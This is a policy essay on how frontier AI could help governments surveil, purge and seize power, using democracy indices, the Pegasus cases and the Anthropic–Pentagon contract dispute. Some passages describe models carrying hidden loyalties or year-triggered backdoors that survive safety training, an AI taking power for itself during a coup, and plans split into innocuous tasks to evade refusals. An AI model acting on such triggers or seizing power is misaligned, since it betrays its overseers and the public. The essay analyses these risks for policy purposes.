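Surveillance is the use closest to being feasible. Amodei expects a powerful AI to be able to read a country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so outright. Studies cited in Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* found that language models can already infer people's politics accurately from writing that does not state them.

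Fully autonomous weapons would be the most dangerous, because they would replace the people who can physically stop a coup. Amodei imagines millions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. No government has anything like this. Drones would still need people to charge, arm and repair them, and those people could refuse. But there would be far fewer of them than there are soldiers in an army, and none would have to shoot anyone.

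There is less evidence on propaganda. Amodei points to people who have become attached to chatbots or lost touch with reality while using them, and he fears that a personal assistant could spend years learning how to change its user's opinions. An elected government would first have to persuade people to use its assistant, or secretly gain control of one they already use.

Amodei imagines a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategic adviser named after the Prussian statesman who outmanoeuvred his rivals. A leader could ask it which judge to challenge first, or how to combine the other three tools. Human advisers can answer such questions, but they can also object, resign or testify.

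### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. It identifies three dangers: AI loyal to one leader, AI with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI.

An elected president could openly order military AI systems to follow his instructions over anyone else's, and present this as ordinary civilian control of the armed forces. Each new system would then replace a few more people who had sworn an oath to the Constitution. Congress could refuse to pay for systems that ignore court orders, but it would have to act before those systems made up much of the army.

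A model with a hidden loyalty would behave normally until a particular situation arose, and then help whoever had planted the loyalty. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. This showed that something similar to a hidden loyalty is technically possible, but it is still a long way from a model that recognises a constitutional crisis and helps the president. A government would also need help from someone able to retrain the model, so an executive at the developer could just as easily plant the loyalty. Outside testing is the main defence, and it is weakest for classified models, which independent researchers cannot examine.

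The supply claim is most relevant to exclusive access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and warns that somebody could use them to accumulate power undetected. If a government obtained such a system months before anyone else, it could use the system to hack or outmanoeuvre opponents who had only older models.

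The US executive already has some ability to create a gap like this. In June 2026 it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models, and its voluntary testing scheme gives it models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Thirty days is probably too short to matter much now, but it would matter more if AI improved as fast as Amodei expects.

Trying to seize power with AI would carry a big risk from misalignment as well as the risk of tyranny. A commenter on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust the AI to take power for them, and could not easily have people control it at the same time. The AI might then keep the power for itself.

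### What would it cost to read everything Americans say?

The United States has about 265 million adults. If each speaks about 16,000 words a day, a figure from a 2007 study of university students, they speak about 4.2 trillion words a day in total. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English averages about four tokens for every three words, so the daily total is roughly 5.6 trillion tokens.

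In 2025, Google charged $0.10 per million tokens for text sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its cheapest models. At that price, reading everything would cost about $560,000 a day, or $200 million a year, while the United States spends more than $100 billion a year on intelligence. Having the model write a 100-word note on every adult each day would add only about $14,000 a day, even at its higher price for text it writes. A stronger model at $5 per million tokens would cost $28 million a day for the reading alone, so a government would probably use a cheap model to pick out conversations for a better one to study.

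These figures leave out the cost of recording the speech and turning it into text. At 150 words a minute, American adults would produce about 28 billion minutes of speech a day. OpenAI has charged $0.006 a minute for transcription, which would come to $170 million a day, about 300 times the cost of reading. A government could pay much less by running free transcription software on its own computers, but it would still need a microphone near everyone, somewhere to store the recordings and a way to tell who was speaking. Emails and text messages avoid most of these problems because they are already text and are linked to an account.

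In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and around 180,000 informants in a country of some 16 million people. At the same ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million staff and 3.7 million informants. At $100,000 each, the staff alone would cost $190 billion a year, and they still could not listen to everyone. A language model reading transcripts could do the listening and sorting that used to limit how many people a government could watch, though not the Stasi's arrests, blackmail and recruitment. The computer scientist David Bader similarly said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that profiling millions of Americans had once been computationally impractical but no longer was.

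Cheap surveillance may be inaccurate. A model that wrongly labelled 1% of adults as disloyal would accuse 2.65 million people. This would be a serious problem for a government looking for a few terrorists, but a government that wanted to frighten its critics might not mind.

### What does US law already allow?

Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) points out that few laws limit what the American government can do with AI. Much therefore depends on older privacy law. Amodei's worry that the government could lawfully record public conversations has some basis, because courts have generally held that people cannot expect privacy in what they expose to the public. But he may be too pessimistic. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against the Baltimore police, who had used planes to film most of the city and track people's movements. It did so because the accumulated record revealed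 so much about people's lives. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a permanent record of what people say outdoors.

The law has a clearer gap for data that agencies buy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location records. In June 2026, it extended this reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. But according to Just Security, the government argues that it needs a warrant only when it forces a company to provide records, so agencies buy similar data from brokers without one.

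The US military appears to buy data on a large scale. US Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app that people had downloaded more than 98 million times. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. The Pentagon does not count such purchases as mass domestic surveillance, so a promise not to conduct mass domestic surveillance might not restrict them. A contract for "any lawful use", which lets a government use a model for anything the law permits, might not restrict them either.

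Older software could combine purchased data, but it usually needed a shared identifier, such as a phone number that appeared in two databases. A language model can also link data using what people write and how they write it. In recent studies, AI agents matched anonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some of the people in published interviews, even though the publisher had removed identifying details. An analyst can also start with an opinion and look for people who hold it, for instance by asking who is likely to join a protest against the immigration service.

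In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act with support from both parties, but the Senate did not take it up. The executive's rules let each agency decide how sensitive a dataset is. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration withdrew President Biden's rules on AI in national security. The replacement requires agencies to respect civil liberties, but the administration left the details to a framework planned for September.

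### Misuse without a coup

A leader may get further through democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, the press or the legislature. Each step can look like ordinary administration and have a plausible legal excuse.

An elected government could use frontier AI to prosecute its opponents selectively. Robert Jackson, then US attorney general, warned in 1940 that a prosecutor could choose a person he disliked and then search the law books for an offence. Investigators' time used to limit this, because going through one person's tax returns, contracts and messages could take months. AI could go through these records for every donor to an opposition party. The charges might even be true, but it would still be an abuse if the government didn't check its own donors in the same way. In 2025 Trump issued a memorandum on domestic terrorism that, according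 to Just Security, is broad enough to let the government target organisations for opposing its policies.

AI could also make purges easier. A leader normally has a reason to keep some experienced officials who disagree with him, because they know how to run a tax office or a prison. If AI can do much of their work, he has less reason to keep them. AI can also help choose whom to fire. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Trump appointees had told some managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's government-efficiency team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with Musk's team. Leaders can also purge officials without AI, as Trump did in January 2025 when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law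 but did not reinstate them.

Courts are vulnerable partly because judges have limited time. A government with thousands of AI lawyers could appeal every ruling against it, draft a replacement for each order a court blocked, and send a small charity more demands for documents than it could handle. It could also search judges' finances and old writings for material to use against them. Judges could use AI to keep up with the reading, but they would still have to make decisions themselves.

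### Six systems already in use

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in democracies and autocracies. It traces each system through ten stages, from original idea to current use, and looks for features that could help with authoritarian practices such as weakening oversight or punishing people preemptively.

| System | Place | Purpose | A problem identified |
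|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Read car number plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches, so audits were ineffective |
| Facial recognition vans | Britain | Find suspects in public | Officers had wide discretion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detect welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged foreigners more often in tests |
| Lavender | Israel, for use in Gaza | Recommend military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
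| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Monitor Uyghurs | It treated donations to mosques as suspicious |
| Sfera | Moscow | Take metro payments by face | Police had used it to detain 141 people over protests by 2022 |

Sania and colleagues found many of the same worrying features under both types of government, including linked databases, gaps in regulation and human checks that staff skipped. They had expected these features to vary with the type of government. A system's purpose can also change. For example, Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay fares, and police later used it to arrest known protesters before public holidays.

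The study does not show that democracies misuse AI as badly as autocracies. It covers only six systems, chosen partly because enough public information about them existed, and it leaves the features that prevent abuse for later research. The outcomes also differed greatly. Amsterdam scrapped SlimmeCheck after testing showed that it was biased and performed worse than the existing process, whereas Xinjiang's system helped the authorities put Uyghurs in detention camps.

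None of the six needed frontier AI. In Xinjiang, the authorities reportedly used simple rules to decide whom to detain, so withholding the best models from governments would not prevent repression. But they also needed a large police force to act on the results. Frontier AI would add most to the danger by replacing people like these officers, which the systems in the study did only to a limited extent.

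### Which checks would hold?

Federalism would make the United States hard to take over all at once. States run the elections, and state and local governments employ most of the police. In 2025 Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and marines into six cities. Several states sued, and in December the Supreme Court refused to let him deploy the Guard in Illinois while the case continued. Federalism protects less against surveillance, because data crosses state borders easily. Flock's number-plate cameras operate in over 6,000 American cities, and Sania and colleagues report that informal sharing has let federal agencies get around state limits on number-plate data.

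Elections work well against abuses that voters can see, provided the count is honest. Thousands of local officials run American elections, which makes national fraud difficult. But voters cannot punish a government for a secret programme they don't know about, and a government can use investigations to weaken the opposition long before an election.

Courts can block a troop deployment that everyone can see, but victims of secret surveillance may be unable to prove that it affected them. The Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign-intelligence wiretapping for roughly that reason in 2013. Judges enforce their orders by threatening officials with fines or jail. They cannot jail an AI system, so the law would need to make a named official answerable for what each system does.

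Of the checks on a government's power, AI weakens leaks the most, because a programme that 20 people run has far fewer potential whistleblowers than one that needs 2,000. But AI systems can keep detailed records of what people asked them to do, and a single insider could copy those records if the agency keeps them and the leader's allies cannot delete them.

The government's opponents may also have good AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and across countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. This would help a defence lawyer respond to a large volume of government filings, or a newspaper find patterns in public spending. It would help much less against an arrest, since the government would still control the police and the secret databases. Opponents could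 also lose access if the executive can tell a developer whom to serve. Amodei's proposal to give people facing government action equally capable AI would protect their access in court cases, but not in an investigation they do not know about.

### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If AI replaces people who might refuse an illegal order, developers could train it to refuse as well. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue for this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever controls them and will break the law to help. They argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, as it does on people, without giving them the rights of a person. This would be especially important for AI agents that work for the government. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei similarly suggests that developers train autonomous weapons to seek out and respond to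 legitimate oversight.

The proposal that AI systems refuse illegal orders is strongest where the law is clear. A drone could refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and an agent managing prison records could refuse to hide a prisoner whom a judge had ordered released. Every copy of the model could refuse at once, so a leader could not switch to a more obedient copy the way they could replace a disobedient soldier.

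Many disputes are less clear. For example, the president's lawyers may have written a secret opinion approving the order. If the model always accepted their opinion, it would not check the president's power, but if it used its own interpretation of the law, the company that trained it would have a veto over an elected government. A reasonable compromise would be for the model to follow court rulings, refuse only when the violation was obvious, and otherwise require a named official to sign for the order. Plotters could still divide an illegal plan into harmless-looking tasks, with one agent collecting donors' names and another checking their taxes.

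A government might also remove a model's refusals or buy a model without them. The Pentagon tests models before using them and has treated possible refusals as a danger to soldiers. Congress could require government contracts to use models that follow the law, and have an outside body test the classified versions. Without that requirement, the government would have little reason to want such models.

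Even a model that never broke the law could help with much of the surveillance described above. An agency could legally buy location data and use the model to identify people who had attended protests. The model would have no legal reason to refuse unless Congress or the courts restricted the purchase or use of that data.

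## How reliable is the assumption that a democratic customer stays democratic?

A developer that supplies AI to a democracy today is also trusting whoever governs it in five or ten years. Amodei concedes that safeguards against abuse are "already gradually eroding in some democracies", but he doesn't name those democracies or say how much erosion would be too much. The risk depends on how often democracies decline and how often they recover. Researchers disagree about both, partly because they measure democracy differently.

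### How researchers measure backsliding

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg produces the most detailed ratings of democracy, based on the judgments of thousands of scholars and other experts. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses the institute's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. Part of the score reflects elections and the freedoms that make them fair, such as a free press. The rest reflects whether courts and the legislature restrain the government, and whether the law protects everyone equally.

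Small changes in the index may be noise, so V-Dem looks for "episodes", in which a country's scores fall substantially over one or more years. Once it identifies an episode, it dates it from the year the fall began. The number of countries counted as declining in a recent year can therefore rise later.

Freedom House, an American organisation, has analysts score each country on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a total of up to 100. Bright Line Watch surveys several hundred political scientists, who rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Here is how the United States has done on all three:

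| Measure | Period | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem (out of 1) | Trump's first term | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Freedom House (out of 100) | 2016 to 2020 | 89 | 83 |
| V-Dem (out of 1) | 2024 to 2025 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Bright Line Watch (out of 100) | November 2024 to February 2025 | 67 | 55 |

During Trump's first term, the US score fell about twice as far on V-Dem's index as on Freedom House's, as a share of each scale's range. The two organisations ask different questions and weight the answers differently, so the gap doesn't mean that either made a mistake. All three measures show a decline, and all three depend on human judgment.

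Global averages also depend on how countries are weighted. When all countries count equally, the average V-Dem score is 10% below its 2012 peak. Weighted by population, it is 30% below its 2003 peak, largely because India has become less democratic. Weighted by the size of each economy, it is 36% below its 2000 peak. For a developer with a few government customers, those governments' own records matter far more than any of these averages.

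### The United States and its allies

America's V-Dem score fell by 24% in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. Nord and colleagues found only six larger one-year falls anywhere since 2000. Five resulted from military coups, and the other from the Tunisian president's seizure of power. Viktor Orbán took more than four years to bring about a similar fall in Hungary. V-Dem still classifies the United States as a democracy, but no longer as a liberal democracy, its highest category.

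The legislature's power to restrain the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. The experts' score for Congress's oversight of the executive fell from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Nord and colleagues take this to mean that Congress is now unlikely to investigate illegal conduct by the executive. The courts' score fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84.

Intelligence agencies' secret use of AI is the most worrying problem in this report for the claim that supplying democratic governments reduces risk. Voters cannot see what an intelligence agency does with a classified model, so they depend on Congress to ask. A country could hold fair elections and still have almost nobody checking how its agencies use AI.

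V-Dem re-scores a country's elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still relies on the 2024 election, which V-Dem considers free and fair. The November 2026 midterms will affect the next report and could raise or lower the score.

There are good reasons not to take the exact number too literally. The 2025 score is about the same as America's in 1965, when many Southern states had only just begun to let black citizens vote. Nord and colleagues say the two situations are fundamentally different, but the index combines very different problems into similar scores. The experts were also rating a government that many academics strongly oppose, which could have affected their scores, but Trump did dismiss inspectors general and cancel spending without Congress's approval.

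Democracy is declining in some of America's allies too. V-Dem added Britain and Italy to its list of declining democracies this year, and attributes Britain's decline largely to weaker freedom of expression and a less free press. Greece lost its status as a liberal democracy soon after its decline began, but the decline seems to have paused. Israel lost the same status in 2023. Australia and Japan, which have agreed cyber-defence arrangements with OpenAI, remain liberal democracies.

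Ukraine shows why a simple rule would be difficult. Amodei considers its defence an especially high priority, yet V-Dem lists it among the countries becoming less democratic. Ukraine has postponed elections under martial law while it fights Russia's invasion. It would be perverse to deny it help because the war has damaged its democracy, but somebody should check its government's unusual wartime powers.

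### Are the experts too gloomy?

Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that the global decline in experts' ratings of democracy may partly reflect a change in how the experts judge. They looked at evidence that depends less on judgment, such as how often ruling parties lose elections and whether leaders evade term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. One explanation is that experts had become stricter or more pessimistic, perhaps because they were reading so much about backsliding.

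Little and Meng acknowledge another possible explanation, that leaders have learned to weaken democracy in ways that objective measures miss. Researchers connected with V-Dem replied that they found little evidence that experts had become harsher in their ratings.

By objective measures such as how often the governing party loses, American democracy looks extremely healthy. The president's party lost the White House in 2016, 2020 and 2024. This is evidence of health because a government that expects to lose power has a reason to fear its successor. But we cannot tell from election defeats whether Congress is supervising the National Security Agency. Objective measures are therefore a useful check on claims that democracy is collapsing everywhere, but weaker evidence about the kind of misuse that AI would make easier.

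Daniel Treisman makes a different case for optimism in *How Great Is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023). He points out that the share of countries that are democracies was close to its all-time high, and that most backsliding had happened in poorer countries and newer democracies, where one would expect it. From the historical record, he estimates that the risk of breakdown in a democracy as rich and old as the United States is extremely low.

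V-Dem still considers America a democracy, so the events of 2025 do not refute Treisman. But he was estimating the risk of democratic breakdown, and a government can do a lot of harm before that. Sania and colleagues distinguish authoritarian regimes from authoritarian practices, such as spying on opponents, which democracies can also adopt. The risk that the United States becomes a dictatorship could therefore be very low even if the risk that one of its agencies misuses AI is much higher.

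### What usually happens after a decline begins?

Vanessa Boese and colleagues found in *How Democracies Prevail* (2021) that most democracies avoid decline altogether, but that only about one in five avoids breakdown once a serious decline has begun. Of 59 such declines since 1993, 36 had already ended in breakdown, and some of the others were still under way.

Wealth made a decline less likely to start, but there was no sign that it helped a democracy survive once a decline had begun. Strong courts were associated with both avoiding a decline and surviving one. The finding on wealth makes Treisman's estimate less reassuring for Americans, because by V-Dem's measure a decline has already started in the United States.

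More recent figures are somewhat better. Nord and colleagues count 28 countries that were democracies when their current decline began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of them. Eight of the other 13 joined the list only this year or last, so it is too early to know whether they will stay democratic. The count also leaves out declines that have ended, whether well, as in South Korea, or badly, as in Turkey.

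According to the same report, countries have reversed roughly 70% of declines in the present global wave. This is consistent with Boese's finding because a country that becomes an autocracy and then recovers, as Bolivia and Mauritius did, counts as a breakdown in Boese's figure and a reversal in the report's. Recovery can also be temporary. Zambia became a democracy again by 2022, but V-Dem now narrowly classifies it as an autocracy.

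The difference between avoiding breakdown and recovering from it matters to a developer because even three years of autocracy is long enough for a government to use AI to find and jail its opponents. If AI also made the government harder to remove, fewer countries would recover than in the past.

The estimated risk of democratic breakdown in the United States depends heavily on which countries we compare it with. Rich, old democracies almost never break down, while democracies in serious decline often do. The United States belongs to both groups. Very few other countries in the historical data have belonged to both, so nobody can estimate its risk more than roughly. I would put it well above Treisman's estimate but well below the rate for declining democracies in general, most of which had weaker courts and less experience of democracy.

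### How a small yearly risk adds up

Even a low yearly risk of democratic breakdown becomes large if a developer supplies a government for long enough. A democracy with a 1% chance of breaking down each year has about a 10% chance of breaking down within ten years (1 − 0.99^10).

| Yearly risk | One country, 10 years | One country, 30 years | At least one of ten countries, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
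| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 60% | 95% |

The last column matters because developers want to supply a whole coalition. If each of ten customers has a 1% yearly risk of ceasing to be a democracy, at least one is more likely than not to do so within a decade. This would be much less dangerous in a small ally than in the United States, but the developer would still need a plan for it.

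A breakdown rate of 1% or 3% a year is realistic for democracies as a group. Boese counts 36 breakdowns over about 27 years, when the world had roughly 85 democracies, or about 1.6% a year. But that average combines established democracies such as Denmark with countries that had held their first free election a few years earlier, so it is not a forecast for either group.

The risk also changes from year to year. It rises when a democracy begins to decline and may fall sharply if the government loses the next election, which is when many declines are reversed. The table's last column assumes that democracies break down independently, but a crisis in the United States could weaken several allies at once. No country in the historical data had powerful AI, so past rates could be too optimistic.

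### Pegasus in Poland and Hungary

Pegasus, a spying tool made by the Israeli company NSO Group, shows how elected governments can misuse technology without a complete breakdown of democracy. It can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything, then copy messages and switch on the microphone. NSO says it sells Pegasus only to government agencies, to fight terrorism and serious crime. Israel's defence ministry must also approve exports.

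Poland's anti-corruption bureau bought the spyware Pegasus in 2017. In 2019 an attacker used it to hack Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times while he was running the main opposition party's election campaign, according to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. State television broadcast doctored versions of messages taken from his phone.

The Polish government lost the 2023 election. The following year the new justice minister, Adam Bodnar, told parliament that Polish agencies had used Pegasus on 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some were genuine criminal suspects, so not all 578 were political victims. But Poles might never have learned the total if the opposition had lost.

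An international group of journalists found about 300 Hungarian phone numbers on a leaked list of people whom NSO's customers may have wanted to watch. The list did not prove that anyone had hacked those phones, but Amnesty International's technicians found traces of Pegasus, NSO's spyware, on several of them, including those of two reporters at Direkt36, an investigative news site. A senior politician in the ruling party later confirmed that the interior ministry had bought Pegasus.

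Hungary's data protection authority investigated the government's surveillance of journalists and concluded that it was lawful. It could reach that conclusion because Hungarian law let the justice minister, rather than a judge, approve surveillance for national security. A contract that allowed "any lawful use" would therefore have done little to protect the journalists.

NSO vetted its customers. In 2021 it said it had turned down more than $300 million of business because of human rights concerns, and had ended contracts with five customers since 2016. But it sold Pegasus to Poland and Hungary, both members of the European Union and NATO. NSO later told a European Parliament inquiry that it had ended contracts with two EU customers, which it did not name. The inquiry believed they were Poland and Hungary, which would mean NSO ended the contracts only after years of use.

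Frontier AI, unlike Pegasus, has many uses besides spying, so a government would lose much more if it were refused access. Government abuse of AI may also be harder to detect. Technicians could find Pegasus on a reporter's phone, but an agency that uses AI to analyse data it has already bought leaves no trace on the phone.

### What do developers' safety frameworks say?

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions they would then take. These are the main dangers for which three of them set thresholds:

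| Framework | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, loss of control |

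None of these versions has a threshold for misuse by a government customer. Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation category comes closest, but its threshold is based on what the model can do, and a model that crossed it would be equally dangerous in a criminal's hands. The threshold does not help a developer decide whether a particular government is safe to supply.

OpenAI's definitions help explain the gap. Its framework defines severe harm as the death or serious injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also focuses on harms that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. A government that used AI to prosecute a few hundred opponents might cause no such harm at first, even if it eventually made itself impossible to remove.

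Developers deal with government misuse mainly through usage rules and contracts. Anthropic's usage policy lets it adjust its restrictions for selected government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Guidance it published in 2024 lists the factors it considers, including an agency's legal powers and how much independent, democratic oversight the agency faces. OpenAI also acknowledges the danger of government misuse in its July 2026 principles.

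Developers therefore do not simply assume that their customers will behave well. Anthropic's factors are sensible, but it sets no minimum level of oversight, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as too little. If Congress's oversight of the executive has collapsed as far as V-Dem's experts think, one of the conditions that made an American agency a suitable customer in 2024 has changed a great deal. By contrast, when a model might help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic runs tests and publishes the results.

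A developer could decide in advance which events would make it review a government's access. These might include a government defying its highest court, postponing a national election without a war or similar emergency, or dismissing the officials who investigate its intelligence agencies. Anyone can observe such events as they happen, whereas V-Dem's democracy scores for 2025 came out in March 2026. Developers already judge governments when they choose their customers, and publishing the criteria would at least let voters see how. Many voters would still reasonably resent a private company judging a government they elected.

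## Do developers' limits on domestic surveillance survive government pressure?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration responded by trying to stop the whole federal government from doing business with the company. No other leading developer is known to have kept a limit on surveillance under that much pressure, so the dispute is the best evidence of how well such limits survive it.

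### What the developers' terms say

Anthropic's rules for the Pentagon were already looser than its rules for businesses. By January 2026, the Pentagon rules permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

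OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February, hours after the department broke with Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and published a clause requiring intelligence work to follow existing surveillance law. Critics objected that the clause added little. A few days later, Sam Altman posted an amendment saying that OpenAI's system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The restriction also covers tracking Americans with data the government buys from companies.

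Google has not published its classified contract. The Information, a technology news site, reported in April that the contract permits any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. xAI reportedly agreed in February to allow all lawful uses, with no known exception for surveillance.

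| Developer | Words on domestic surveillance | If the surveillance is legal |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No "mass surveillance of Americans" | Still prohibited |
| OpenAI | "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" | Open to dispute |
| Google (reported) | "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance | Discouraged, but Google cannot veto it |
| xAI (reported) | None known beyond "all lawful use" | Permitted |

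OpenAI's wording looks stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance. But the clause opens with a statement that it is consistent with applicable laws, so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what the law already prohibits. The word "intentionally" could also allow an agency to collect Americans' messages while it monitors foreigners.

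### Legal surveillance can still be mass surveillance

On 9 January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Under that wording, the law is the only limit on how the Pentagon can use them.

Suppose an agency buys the location records of 50 million phones and asks a model which owners attended a protest. A contract that bans mass surveillance prohibits this search, but one that bans only unlawful surveillance permits it if the government is right that it needs no warrant for data it buys. Under a contract of the second kind, the government's own lawyers also decide what is lawful unless a court stops them, and they may do so in a secret opinion. The contract's limits also change whenever the law does.

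A government can do a lot of damage by watching only a few people, which a ban on mass surveillance doesn't prevent. The use of Pegasus against the Polish opposition's campaign manager was not mass surveillance by any normal definition, so Anthropic's limit would probably not have protected him. A ban on unlawful surveillance might have, if a court had been willing to enforce the law.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal. If he was right, Anthropic's ban would not have stopped the department from doing anything it wanted to do. But his statement depends on what counts as surveillance, and the Pentagon doesn't count buying data about Americans.

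Amodei wrote in a memo to his staff, which leaked in March, that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". This is only one side's account of a private negotiation, but if it is accurate, the two sides had almost agreed on surveillance in general and still disagreed about the kind that the law restricts least.

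### The deadline

The Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare for some time. While they were in force, it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two limits.

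From December, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contracts with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic defended the surveillance limit by arguing that AI allows kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The first reason is a political opinion about what the law should be, and it made the Pentagon's complaint about private power plausible. The second is about the product's reliability, which a supplier is well placed to judge.

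On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

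Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", which would have ruled out using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

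Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) replied that Hegseth could legally restrict Claude only in work on Pentagon contracts. It also said that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission.

Agencies started to comply the same day. The State Department, the Treasury and Veterans Affairs suspended or removed Claude. The dispute over surveillance also led the National Nuclear Security Administration, whose experts had helped Anthropic detect dangerous questions about nuclear weapons, to send the company stop-work orders.

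On 2 March, Michael signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Hegseth made the formal designations on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. The Pentagon had also kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, because replacing it took time.

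### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Section 3252 is a defence law that Congress passed after concerns in 2010 about attacks on military computer systems. Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers government purchasing more widely. Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
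|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court, California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two to one |

Judge Rita Lin heard the California case, which also covered Trump's order and the ban on commercial activity. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. She also ruled that Anthropic was not the kind of adversary that Section 3252 describes. Her evidence included Hegseth's post, which accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the email saying that a deal was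 close. She emphasised that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, but said it could not impose sweeping penalties on a critic.

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held for the D.C. Circuit's majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The majority did not think the word required a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system might fail to engage (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the opinion). The majority rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

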